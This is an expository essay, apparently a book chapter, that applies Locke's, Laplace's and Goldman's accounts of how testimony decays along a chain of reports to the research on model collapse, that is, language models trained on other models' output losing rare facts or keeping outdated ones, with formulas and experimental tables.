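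Locke was objecting to people who trusted an opinion more as it grew older. A claim that no sensible person would have believed when it was new could later pass for certain simply because others had repeated it. Locke answered that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". If one man saw something and hundreds cite him, there is still only one witness. The citations may also be less accurate than what he said, because people misquote each other out of passion, self-interest or carelessness.

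Locke makes two claims here, that repeating a report can't add support for it and that each retelling takes some away. Only the first would hold if every retelling were an exact copy. He had no objection to counting witnesses. He thought nobody could help believing many witnesses who agree and whom there is no reason to suspect, as with Julius Caesar's victory over Pompey.

### Printers and copyists

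In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume treats belief as a kind of liveliness that passes from what a person sees or remembers to the ideas she connects with it, fading a little at each step. News of Caesar passed through many people before the first historian wrote it down, and then through many copies. Hume's theory seemed to imply that modern readers should hardly believe in Caesar, and that later generations should believe in him even less. Hume thought this was contrary to common sense.

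Hume answered that the links are all alike. Each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, and "after we know one we know all of them", so the mind follows a long chain almost as easily as a short one. But he assumed that historical evidence starts out as full proof, with no real doubt at any link. He admitted that if the links were only probable, every history and tradition would eventually lose its force.

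Hume's explanation shows why people still believe in Caesar, but it doesn't justify the belief. Errors can build up along a chain of identical links even if no one notices them. His example is better, because a good printer very rarely gets a famous name wrong, and a chain of links that accurate can be long and still be reliable.

### The chain formula

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how quickly a chain of reports loses its value. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether the bridge closed on 14 May or 15 May. Each reporter repeats the answer he received with probability r and otherwise gives the other one. If the answer he received is right with probability q, his own can be right in two ways. He may repeat a right answer, or he may garble a wrong one and so restore the truth. His chance of being right is therefore

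rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

Prevost and Lhuilier, in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), had already described the second way with the phrase "the double lie gives the truth". Subtracting one half from that expression and rearranging gives

(2r − 1)(q − 1/2)

A coin toss would give the right answer half the time, so q − 1/2 measures how much better than a coin toss a report is. Each link multiplies that advantage by 2r − 1. The first reporter starts from the fact itself, where q is 1 and the advantage is 1/2. After n links, the chance that the last report is right is therefore

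1/2 + (1/2)(2r − 1)^n

This is a special case of a formula in Laplace's *De la probabilité des témoignages*, which allows any number of possible answers and a different reliability for each witness. The table gives the result for three values of r.

| Links | r = 0.90 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

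At r = 0.95, the date the user gets from the four reports in the bridge story would be right about 83 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that each reporter relies only on the one before, that all are equally reliable, and that their errors are unrelated to each other and to which answer is true. It gives the probability that the reported answer is true only if the two answers were equally likely before anyone spoke.

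The number of possible answers also matters. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace's popular account, describes a chain of 20 witnesses, each with a reliability of 9/10, and puts the probability of what they report at less than 1/8. That figure is 0.9 to the 20th power, the chance that no witness made a mistake. It suits questions with so many possible answers that a second mistake almost never restores the truth. For a question with 31 possible answers, such as a date in May, Laplace's general formula gives about 60 percent after ten links at r = 0.95, compared with 67 percent for two possible answers.

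In every version, a long enough chain leaves the hearer knowing no more than she did before she heard the report. Laplace thought that printing could slow this decay but never stop it. Very accurate copying can slow it a great deal. If each copyist gets a given fact wrong once in 10,000 times, the two-answer formula gives a 99 percent chance that the fact is correct after 100 copies and a 91 percent chance after 1,000.

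The most doubtful assumption is that nobody checks. If the sixth of ten reporters ignores what the fifth told him and goes to look at the bridge, the chain starts again with him, and the last report is right 80 percent of the time instead of 67.

Even partial checking helps. Suppose each reporter catches and corrects half of the wrong answers that reach him, never changes a right one, and then makes his own mistakes at the usual rate. If an incoming answer is wrong with probability e, the outgoing one is wrong with probability

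(1 − r) + (2r − 1)(e/2)

With r = 0.95, the error rate never rises above about 9 percent, however long the chain. If each reporter caught only one wrong answer in ten, the limit would be about 26 percent. These limits hold only if reporters check against the bridge itself or a good record of it. A reporter who instead changes unusual dates to more common ones will remove some errors and add others.

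Burge and other defenders of the transmission view would agree with Locke that repetition can't add support, but they think a chain of careful reporters can pass knowledge on without loss. Locke's concern applies to a hearer who can't tell whether everyone in the chain was careful. She has reason to doubt a report that reaches her through a long chain of unknown reporters, even if none of them made a mistake.

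An anti-reductionist can accept this by treating the length of the chain as a defeater once the hearer learns of it. A local reductionist can instead check model B's answers against the highway authorities' records, which tests the whole chain at once, so there is no need to count the links or estimate r.

### When several reports agree

Suppose the user had read that the bridge would stay open until June. She thinks there is only one chance in ten that it closed on 14 May, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then finds a website which says that it did. The weight of this report is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the website would report the closure if it had happened, divided by the probability that it would do so if it hadn't. A source that is right nine times in ten on yes-or-no questions of this kind has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Multiplying her odds by the ratio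 gives her new odds:

- One report: 1/9 × 9 = 1, so the odds are even.
- Three independent reports: 1/9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81, so the odds are 81 to 1.
- Three exact copies of one report: 1/9 × 9 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the odds are still even.

Three independent reports would raise her confidence from 10 percent to nearly 99 percent, but three copies of one report would raise it only to 50 percent, even though she might see the same three web pages in both cases.

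Independent sources can still agree often, because accurate sources tend to give the same answers. Zach Barnett notes in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six on yes-or-no questions must agree at least two-thirds of the time. They are independent in the relevant sense if, given the truth, learning one person's answer doesn't change the probability of the other's.

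Agreement between independent witnesses is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. In *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, a chapter of his popular essay, Laplace imagines someone drawing one of a hundred numbers from an urn. One witness tells the truth nine times in ten and another seven times in ten, and both say that the number was 2. The chance that they are wrong is 1 in 2,080, because two liars choosing separately would seldom pick the same number. With only two numbers in the urn, the chance would be 1 in 22.

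Laplace adds that the witnesses must have no secret agreement. If they always chose the same false number when both lied, the chance of error with a hundred numbers would also rise to 1 in 22. Three websites are unlikely to have made up "14 May" separately, but they could easily have copied it from one another.

If the original is missing, comparing imperfect copies can recover some of what the copying lost. Suppose the woman is right 90 percent of the time, and three websites each repeat her answer with 95 percent accuracy. One website's report has a likelihood ratio of about 6. If all three agree, their combined ratio is almost 9, since it's unlikely that all of them garbled her answer. Locke was right that there is a limit, because adding more websites cannot raise the ratio above 9, the ratio for the woman's own answer.

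### Goldman's followers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who knows nothing about a subject should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether she should join the larger side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as accurate as the guru, but someone who already knows his opinion learns nothing from theirs.

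Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. Suppose a source and a follower both assert a claim. The follower multiplies the weight of the source's report by

P(follower asserts it, given that the source does and it is true) / P(follower asserts it, given that the source does and it is false)

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 for someone who repeats only 80 percent, or 40 percent, of what the guru says, provided he is just as likely to repeat a falsehood as a truth. Goldman calls anyone like this a **non-discriminating reflector**.

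A person's agreement adds weight to a report only if he is more likely to agree when the source is right than when the source is wrong. He might be a second eyewitness, who would have seen for himself if the first was mistaken. Or he might listen to the source's reasons, look for objections the source missed, and agree only after answering them.

Goldman observes that if people's opinions deserve some trust even without evidence that they are reliable, the number of people who hold an opinion seems to matter a great deal. That looks like a problem for anti-reductionists, who accept this default trust, because a rumour would gain weight with each person who repeated it. They can reply that a right to believe each speaker doesn't determine how much support a second speaker's report adds to the first. A hearer who learns that the second speaker was copying should stop counting him separately,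 though she may still think both are honest. Until she learns this, she can count him separately without breaking the rule of default trust.

Reductionists have a problem too. Fricker asks hearers for evidence that a speaker is reliable. The guru's followers would pass that test, since their record is the same as his, but the hearer would still lack evidence about how the speakers' reports depend on one another.

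Someone who hears the same report from several sources can't just assume that the sources are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume independence when they have no evidence either way. Goldman disagreed because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. His reply applies even more strongly to chatbots, since competing developers have trained on the same web archive. It is unclear how well people allow for this in practice. According to *Social influence and informational independence*, participants in one recent study gave less weight to opinions that weren't independent, while those in another did not.

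### Whether dependent believers can add weight

David Coady (2006), a different philosopher from C. A. J. Coady, argues in *When experts disagree* that what he calls Goldman's non-independence principle isn't true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of "going by the numbers", which means giving weight to how many experts hold a view.

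Coady also thinks the principle points towards an important truth, which he illustrates with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, after seeing what others chose. If the first two diners in a street pick the same restaurant, a third may reasonably follow them even though a friend recommended the place next door. Everyone after her may do the same. None of them is a slavish follower, but the full restaurant is little better evidence than the first two diners' choices.

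Jennifer Lackey has a more detailed objection, which Barnett explains with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives another, which Chad copies. Lackey says that whether Chad's answer counts in Beth's favour depends on how he copied it. His reliance on Beth is autonomous if he considers whether she is reliable, watches for reasons for doubt, and compares her answer with what he already believes. He has then either double-checked the answer or vetted Beth, and both seem to be worth something. If he would have copied anything at all, his answer is worthless, but Lackey thinks his irrationality already explains that. She therefore sees no need for a rule that dependent opinions add nothing.

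Dependence can also be partial. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's point with two experts who accept a claim after reading the same new book. Each brings their own expertise to the book, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than if she heard from only one.

Barnett argues that someone's agreement provides no evidence if an observer could have been certain of it in advance. Chad's agreement adds no support to Beth's answer if he double-checks her work but never changes anything. If he would catch half of her mistakes, he is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right.

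When Chad vets Beth and then copies her exam answer, Barnett agrees that Chad's good opinion of her is evidence. But that opinion would be just as useful if Chad had fallen ill and missed the exam, so once an observer knows that he has vetted Beth, his copied answer adds no further evidence.

Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent even when nobody has copied anyone. Suppose millions of people separately discover the same way to judge a chicken's sex, by watching how it struts. Nobody can misapply the method, and it is right 90 percent of the time. If they all say that a chicken is male, the probability that it is male is still only 90 percent, because they all used the same method and were bound to agree.

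Barnett has the stronger argument. Lackey is right that merely knowing Chad copied Beth doesn't tell us what his answer is worth. But Chad's agreement adds weight only if he might have disagreed, and was more likely to do so if Beth was wrong. Goldman's ratio already accounts for this, since a careful copier isn't a non-discriminating reflector.

### When a model is a reflector

Goldman's ratio suggests a test for a model B trained on the output of a model A. A researcher could collect claims that model A got right and others it got wrong, then count how often model B repeats each kind. If model B repeats 80 percent of both, it is a non-discriminating reflector of model A on those subjects. If it repeats 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four.

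If model A's summary was model B's only source for the bridge date, model B is probably a reflector on that question, because it would have learned 15 May just as easily if the summary had said so. This holds even if model B sometimes forgets or garbles dates. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die before each question and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. Chad sometimes disagrees with Beth, and he is right more often than not if she is reliable. But anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns only about the die from Chad's. So occasional disagreement between two models doesn't show that their agreement on other questions is independent.

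If model B's training data also included the bus timetable and the letter about the detour, a wrong date from model A would conflict with those documents, and model B might be less likely to repeat it. This depends on how training combines conflicting sources.

Filtering model A's dates against the council's records would also help, because model B would then be trained on few of model A's mistakes and so repeat few of them. Testing model A's overall accuracy before training on its output is more like Chad vetting Beth. The test results are a good reason to trust model A, but they would be just as good if nobody had trained model B.

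Models can also be dependent without learning from each other, like Barnett's chicken-sexers. If three chatbots all tend to give an article's date instead of the event's, they may give the user the same wrong date, and their agreement will look more impressive because the date is so specific. Similarly, asking one chatbot the same question a hundred times can reduce the effect of random variation in its answers, but it adds no new information about the bridge.

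A model can still be more reliable than any of its sources. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three friends who worked independently and accepts the majority answer. If each friend is right 90 percent of the time, Dawn is right about 97 percent of the time. Someone who has seen all three answers learns nothing more from Dawn, but for anyone else she is the best person to ask. A model trained on many separate reports of an earthquake could be useful in the same way to a user who has no time to read them. But the date of the bridge closure came from one woman, so model B had no majority to follow.

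## What happens to models trained on model output

A language model passes on far more than the single answer each of Laplace's witnesses gave, because its output reflects how common every phrase and claim was in its training text. A lineage is a series of models in which each trains partly or wholly on the output of the one before. Researchers worry about **model collapse**, roughly a loss of quality or variety in a lineage as synthetic text replaces fresh data. Fresh data is training text that brings in information from outside the lineage, usually because people wrote it about the world.

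### A curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest lineage uses numbers instead of language. Suppose that bridge closures last 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 4 days, and that their lengths follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A model of closures then needs only two numbers, the mean and the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the observed lengths most probable. These are the sample's mean and the average squared distance from it.

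Now let the model generate M closure lengths at random, fit a new curve to them, and repeat. The fitted variance tends to come out slightly too small, because the points in a sample lie closer on average to their own mean than to the true one. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/M, so

expected variance after n rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/M)^n

With M = 100, an average of about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds, which corresponds to a fall in the standard deviation from 4 days to about 2.4. A few unusually wide lineages pull up that average, and the median lineage keeps only about 13 percent of the variance.

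Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which holds the expected variance steady. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. The errors multiply, so a round that halves the variance followed by one that raises it by half leaves 75 percent of the original variance. The mean also drifts, because once a sample averages 20.5 days, nothing pulls later samples back towards 20.

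Rare cases disappear first. Under the original curve, about one closure in 370 differs from the 20-day average by 12 days or more. If the average stays the same and the variance falls to 37 percent of its original value, fewer than one in a million do, and closures of about 20 days become more common.

The same thing happens to separate claims. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences that a model generates gives 14 May as the date of the bridge closure, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the date. If none does, and later models train only on text generated by their predecessors, no later model can recover it. A claim found in ten sentences per 1,000 would almost certainly survive that round. But if the rounds continue indefinitely, a single sentence eventually replaces all the others, and each sentence's chance of being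 that one equals its original share.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

Researchers attribute collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is sampling error, which arises because every sample is finite. Second, a model may have too little capacity to represent the data. For example, if half of all closures last 5 days and half last 35, a single normal curve fitted to those lengths will peak at 20 days, even though no closure lasts 20 days. Third, the training procedure may miss the best fit the model could have achieved. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates this third error by adding random noise to the fitted mean and variance, and the curve collapses much sooner than with exact fitting.

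The way a model generates text can speed up the loss of rare cases. Many systems have a setting called temperature, and a low temperature makes probable words even more likely. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that this removes rare cases from the text before the next model trains on it.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models in their *Nature* paper, which made model collapse widely known. They used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million weights that was small even when Meta released it in 2022. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For every block of 64 tokens in the collection, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64, which produced a synthetic collection of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that collection and continued for nine generations. They ran each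 version of the experiment five times.

The results were measured by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the original collection reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34 on real Wikipedia text that it had not trained on.

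In one version, later generations trained on no original text, with a reported performance loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points. In the other, each generation's training included a random 10 percent of the original text, and performance declined only slightly. This suggests that a little original text helps a lot, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because models in the 10 percent version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

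More of the generated text became highly predictable to the first model, as the theory implies. Later models also produced more text that the first model would hardly ever have produced, because they added errors of their own. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

That example has appeared in many accounts of model collapse, but the original model's answer to the same passage wasn't good either. It said that an "18th-century" church dated from the late 19th century. The team also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, and this probably narrowed the output. When they penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled. The experiment shows that a small model can deteriorate within a few generations when it trains on unselected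 output. Whether developers' models will also deteriorate depends on how closely their developers' methods resemble those in the experiment.

### Keeping the old text

The harsher version of the *Nature* experiment discarded all the old training text. This is an important difference from usual practice, since Vu, Reeves and Wenger found that developers typically reuse some old text when they update a model.

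Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing training data with model output to adding model output to the existing data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size. In some runs this replaced the previous collection, and in others the team added it to all the earlier data. Test error rose in every run that replaced the data, and stayed level or fell in the runs that kept it.

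Keeping data also gives later models more to train on, so the team also tested making each new collection entirely synthetic but as large as the accumulated one. Models trained on these collections still got worse, though more slowly.

The mathematics explains why. The team analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Each round adds some random noise to the fitted weights. If the data is replaced each time, the noise from every round counts in full, and after n rounds the average squared error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by only 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The total is

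first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds there are. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replace data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

When developers keep the original data and add each model's output to it, every new model trains on the first report as well as all the retellings. This isn't really a chain of testimony in Locke's sense, because the new model is like a court that has the original record and every copy.

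This result extends further for some types of model than for others. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that under standard statistical assumptions, a lineage fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as the original data's share of the total approaches zero. But they also construct cases that break some of those assumptions, where a lineage can collapse arbitrarily fast even though the original data is still in the training set. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, finds that in regression and curve-fitting, lineages collapse unless the data grows fast enough or old data remains in use.

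A low average error can also hide losses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, and even when they kept all the data, test error rose slowly and the generated faces became less varied. The later models still produced both men and women but apparently no longer produced glasses or accessories, the kind of detail that early collapse removes.

The experiment with stories is also limited because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data was already synthetic. It shows that a lineage of models can stay close to the text it started with, whoever wrote it. If the newspaper had printed the wrong date for the bridge, keeping the old text would preserve the mistake.

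### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Developers rely on the fact that models improve as training data grows. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop this improvement. For large training sets, the error is approximately

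σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of weights the model must learn, and σ² measures the noise in the data. The synthetic share of the data is p, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second.

If σ² and c² are both 1 and 10 percent of the data is synthetic, the error is 0.02 with 100 examples per weight and 0.0101 with 10,000. A hundred times as much data only roughly halves the error. With real data alone, the error would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001.

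As they warn, a synthetic share of 1 percent can be enough to cause this. But in the same example the error would level off at 0.0001, and a developer would need about 10,000 examples per weight before the synthetic data accounted for even half of the error. How much this matters depends on how bad the synthetic data is and how much accuracy the developer needs.

The team also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on mixtures of simple stories and another model's imitations of them. When the mixture included a moderate amount of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as the team added data. Based on their theory, the researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but they had not observed this in the language models.

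Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over many rounds of training, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as the training set grows. Their results are compatible because error can level off at a higher level than real data would have given.

The two teams also assumed different sources for synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues hold its flaws constant, as if every page came from one model that always made the same mistakes. In the other study, each synthetic batch comes from a model in the lineage, and more data per round would make all of those models more accurate. The first model's error would fall, and so would the ceiling, which is 1.64 times that error. More summaries from a model that habitually gives the article's date instead of the event's won't help anyone learn when bridges close, but summaries from a better model might.

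Dohmatob and colleagues use "synthetic data" to mean any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. Their theorem would apply equally to text by people who all made the same mistake, so it is about errors that don't average out. It doesn't show that model-written text is harmful when it is accurate.

### Eight definitions

The two studies also define collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. Three concern the average error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. A fourth is that additional data improves models less than it used to. The other four concern the output: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole groups of cases disappear or merge, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things unlike anything in the original data.

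Researchers can therefore look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. In one experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it regarded this as collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar problem in the work of Shumailov and colleagues. Under the *Nature* team's theorem, the fitted normal curve ends up, on average, infinitely far from the original because its mean wanders, not because rare cases are lost. In the language-model experiment, as described in its 2023 preprint, perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, so performance did get worse, but not without limit as in the theorem.

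Schaeffer and colleagues mainly argue that the catastrophic predictions rest on conditions unlike those in which developers work. Existing internet text remains available after a model is trained. Training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and developers have become better at filtering them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect no catastrophic rise in average error. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but say nobody knows how many or how quickly.

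They also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the example with 1,000 sentences, the expected number of rounds before only one sentence remains is proportional to the number of sentences sampled times their entropy, a measure of variety. If real text behaved like this, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

This is a good answer to the fear that models will end up writing gibberish, but it is not very reassuring about the bridge, because the date can vanish in the first round, long before only two sentences remain. Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the position paper's four authors, also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the papers' agreement that accumulating data prevents runaway error shouldn't count as two independent opinions. The point about realistic conditions is convincing regardless of who makes it. Xie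 and Hu's review, which calls collapse inevitable without real data and generally irreversible, describes the closed loop accurately but is a poor guide to what developers do.

### One outside data point

News reports in May 2026 made model collapse sound completely solved. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a single data point from the outside world was enough to prevent it "in all cases". The underlying paper, by Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi, appeared in *Physical Review Letters*.

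The result is about **exponential families**, a class of fairly simple statistical models. In Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, an earlier version of the paper, the probability of an outcome s has the form

exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … ) / Z

Each φ is a fixed feature of the outcome, such as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Each θ is an adjustable number that makes outcomes with that feature more or less likely, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The normal curve belongs to this class. The worked examples are the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of closures in a year, and the Ising model, which can be pictured as a set of switches, each up or down. King's College London says the team also found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. These results don't cover large language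 models, and the team says it hopes to test larger neural networks.

When such a model trains by maximum likelihood only on its own output, it always collapses. In the simplest Ising model, all the switches end up the same way in every sample. If each round's training data also includes one data point from outside, the switches keep varying, however much synthetic data there is. The outside point has to be included in every round, not just at the start.

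Adding one outside point to a million synthetic ones works because sampling error in a large synthetic sample is small and has no preferred direction. The outside point's pull is very weak, but it is always towards the truth, so it adds up over many rounds.

A model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. For the Poisson example, the formula of Jangjoo and colleagues implies that with one outside point per round, the model's estimate of the average varies around the true value, with a typical error as large as that of an average of two real observations. If a region actually averages 10 closures a year, the estimate will often be off by two or more, even if every round includes a million synthetic data points. With 50 outside points per round, the estimate would be about as accurate as an average of 100 real observations.

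The claim about "all cases" also goes further than the 2025 version of the paper, which says that the benefit of outside data depends on the details of the model and the source. The team found that building in a prior, an initial assumption about which values are plausible, can sometimes prevent collapse without outside data. But with the prior they tried in the Poisson example, the estimated average still fell to zero.

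Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also finds that a lineage's long-run behaviour changes once any outside source contributes samples, however small its share. That makes the basic finding more credible, but extending it to facts is much harder. A Poisson model has one adjustable number, so any outside observation helps to correct it. A language model has to store millions of largely unrelated facts, so a council notice about one bridge doesn't help it learn when another one closed.

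In *Lost in Retraining*, an article from the Trieste physics institute where Marsili works, Foffano reports Marsili's view that the same mathematics could help describe word-of-mouth communication. The outside point resembles the reporter in Laplace's chain who goes to look at the bridge, but it makes up only a tiny part of what the next model learns.

### Whether every link loses something

Locke thought that each retelling weakens a report. In a closed loop this is true on average, but some retellings improve the report. Suppose someone estimates the average length of closures from 100 real ones, then generates 100 synthetic closures from the fitted curve and estimates the average again. The second estimate will be closer to the truth about 35 percent of the time, because the new sampling error sometimes cancels part of the old one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025)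 calculates the probability of such improvements for several kinds of model. Prevost and Lhuilier described the equivalent in testimony, where two successive lies can produce the truth. Nobody can tell which rounds improved the estimate without checking against real closures.

Developers have also found that training on synthetic text can make the next model in a lineage better than it would otherwise have been. For example, the small model trained on synthetic text alone beat its Wikipedia-trained twin. These successes are consistent with the experiments on collapse, because developers usually bring in information from outside the models. When DatologyAI had web pages rewritten for the Trinity models, the pages could supply facts that were missing from the rewriting model's weights. Checking output against something reliable before training on it also adds outside information.

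Synthetic text can present existing information in a form that models learn from more easily, but training models only on model output can't add information about the world. Locke's claim that repetition never adds support therefore holds up better than his claim that every retelling reduces it.

How much a link loses also depends on how often the claim appears. "Paris is the capital of France" is so common that it would survive many rounds of careless copying. The date of the bridge closure may be on only two web pages and could disappear at the first link. If the newspaper's article stays in the archive, each new model has another chance to learn the date, but it may not be a good chance, since the article is a smaller share of the training text each time. Perplexity wouldn't reveal the loss, because it is an average over all the tokens in a test and one missing date would barely change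 it.

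## How facts are lost or go out of date in a lineage

Models can lose facts or keep outdated ones, and *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) treats these as separate problems. For example, a model can lose the date on which a bridge closed, even though that date remains true. A model that perfectly copied the sentence "The bridge is closed" will be wrong once the bridge reopens. Theories of model collapse have mostly dealt with lost facts, because they rest on the assumption that what a model should know stays the same.

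### What a lineage retains

Le follows facts through a lineage that trains on a mixture of fresh and synthetic text. Three numbers determine what happens to them:

- φ is the chance that the fresh text supplies a fact to the next model.
- σ is copying fidelity, the chance that the synthetic text passes on a fact that the previous model had.
- u is the chance that the fact changes between one model and the next.

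The next model has a fact right if the fresh text supplies it. Failing that, the previous model must have had it right, the synthetic text must pass it on, and it must still be true. If the current model has a share q of the facts right, the next model's share is

φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q

After enough generations, the share settles at a value that no longer changes:

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

Suppose fresh text supplies 20 percent of the facts and copying preserves 90 percent. If the facts never change (u = 0), the lineage settles at 0.2/0.28, or about 71 percent of the facts. If one fact in ten changes between generations (u = 0.1), it settles at 0.2/0.352, or about 57 percent. Without fresh text (φ = 0), imperfect copying eventually loses every fact, much as Laplace's chain of reporters does when nobody checks the facts directly.

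Le gives a similar equation for the share of facts that the lineage still holds in an outdated form. With the same numbers, this share settles at about 15 percent. The lineage therefore has an answer for about 71 percent of facts in either world, but in the changing world a fifth of those answers are out of date. A user who looked only at how often the model had an answer would see no difference between the two worlds.

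### Rare words in two books

Le first tested the fixed-world case on trigram models, which predict each word mainly from the two before it. These models are crude, but a researcher can count exactly what they contain. Each lineage started with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick* and ran for 12 generations. The table shows the number of rare words left in the training text as a percentage of the starting number. A rare word is any word outside the book's 1,000 most frequent.

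| Training text | Darwin | Melville |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 20 | 18 |
| 10% fresh | 49 | 47 |
| 30% fresh | 75 | 73 |
| 50% fresh | 86 | 87 |
| All earlier text kept | 100 | 100 |

In a batch that was 10 percent fresh text, the fresh part contained only 15 percent of Darwin's rare words. The lineage kept 49 percent of them because synthetic text carried forward words from earlier fresh text.

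A calculation that treats each generation as a random sample of the previous text predicted the mixed and all-synthetic results to within 3 percentage points, without being adjusted to fit them. Trigram models therefore seem to lose rare words almost entirely by chance.

Le fine-tuned OPT-125m, the small model from the *Nature* experiment, on Wikipedia text for ten generations, starting from the original pretrained weights each time. With only synthetic text, 59 percent of the rare words survived, while random sampling alone would have left 33 percent. The extra words probably came from the pretrained weights, which were trained on text outside the lineage.

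Filtering could undo this advantage. When each generation kept only the half of the output that the model rated most probable, 5 percent of the rare words survived, compared with 57 percent when it kept a random half. A developer who selects synthetic text because it looks typical may discard rare facts. In the trigram lineages, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them, but also the errors around them, and the models became worse at predicting human text.

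### Two thousand people who move house

To study facts as well as rare words, Le also invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. The training text indicated where they lived in 16 kinds of sentence, such as "X lives in Y" and "X took the train back to Y". It mentioned 200 of the people hundreds of times each, another 800 a few times each and the remaining 1,000 about once each. Le set the probability that each person would move to another city between generations.

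Each generation of OPT-125m trained on a mixture of fresh, up-to-date sentences and sentences from the previous generation's model. It started from the original pretrained weights in "restart" lineages and from the previous generation's weights in "inherit" lineages. The table gives results with 30 percent fresh text, as percentages of all 2,000 people, averaged over generations 6 to 10. An outdated answer names a city where the person used to live.

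| Chance of moving | Restart, correct | Restart, outdated | Inherit, correct | Inherit, outdated | Only fresh text, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 55 |
| 10% | 18 | 3 | 50 | 8 | 53 |
| 20% | 15 | 5 | 40 | 14 | 52 |
| 40% | 12 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 53 |

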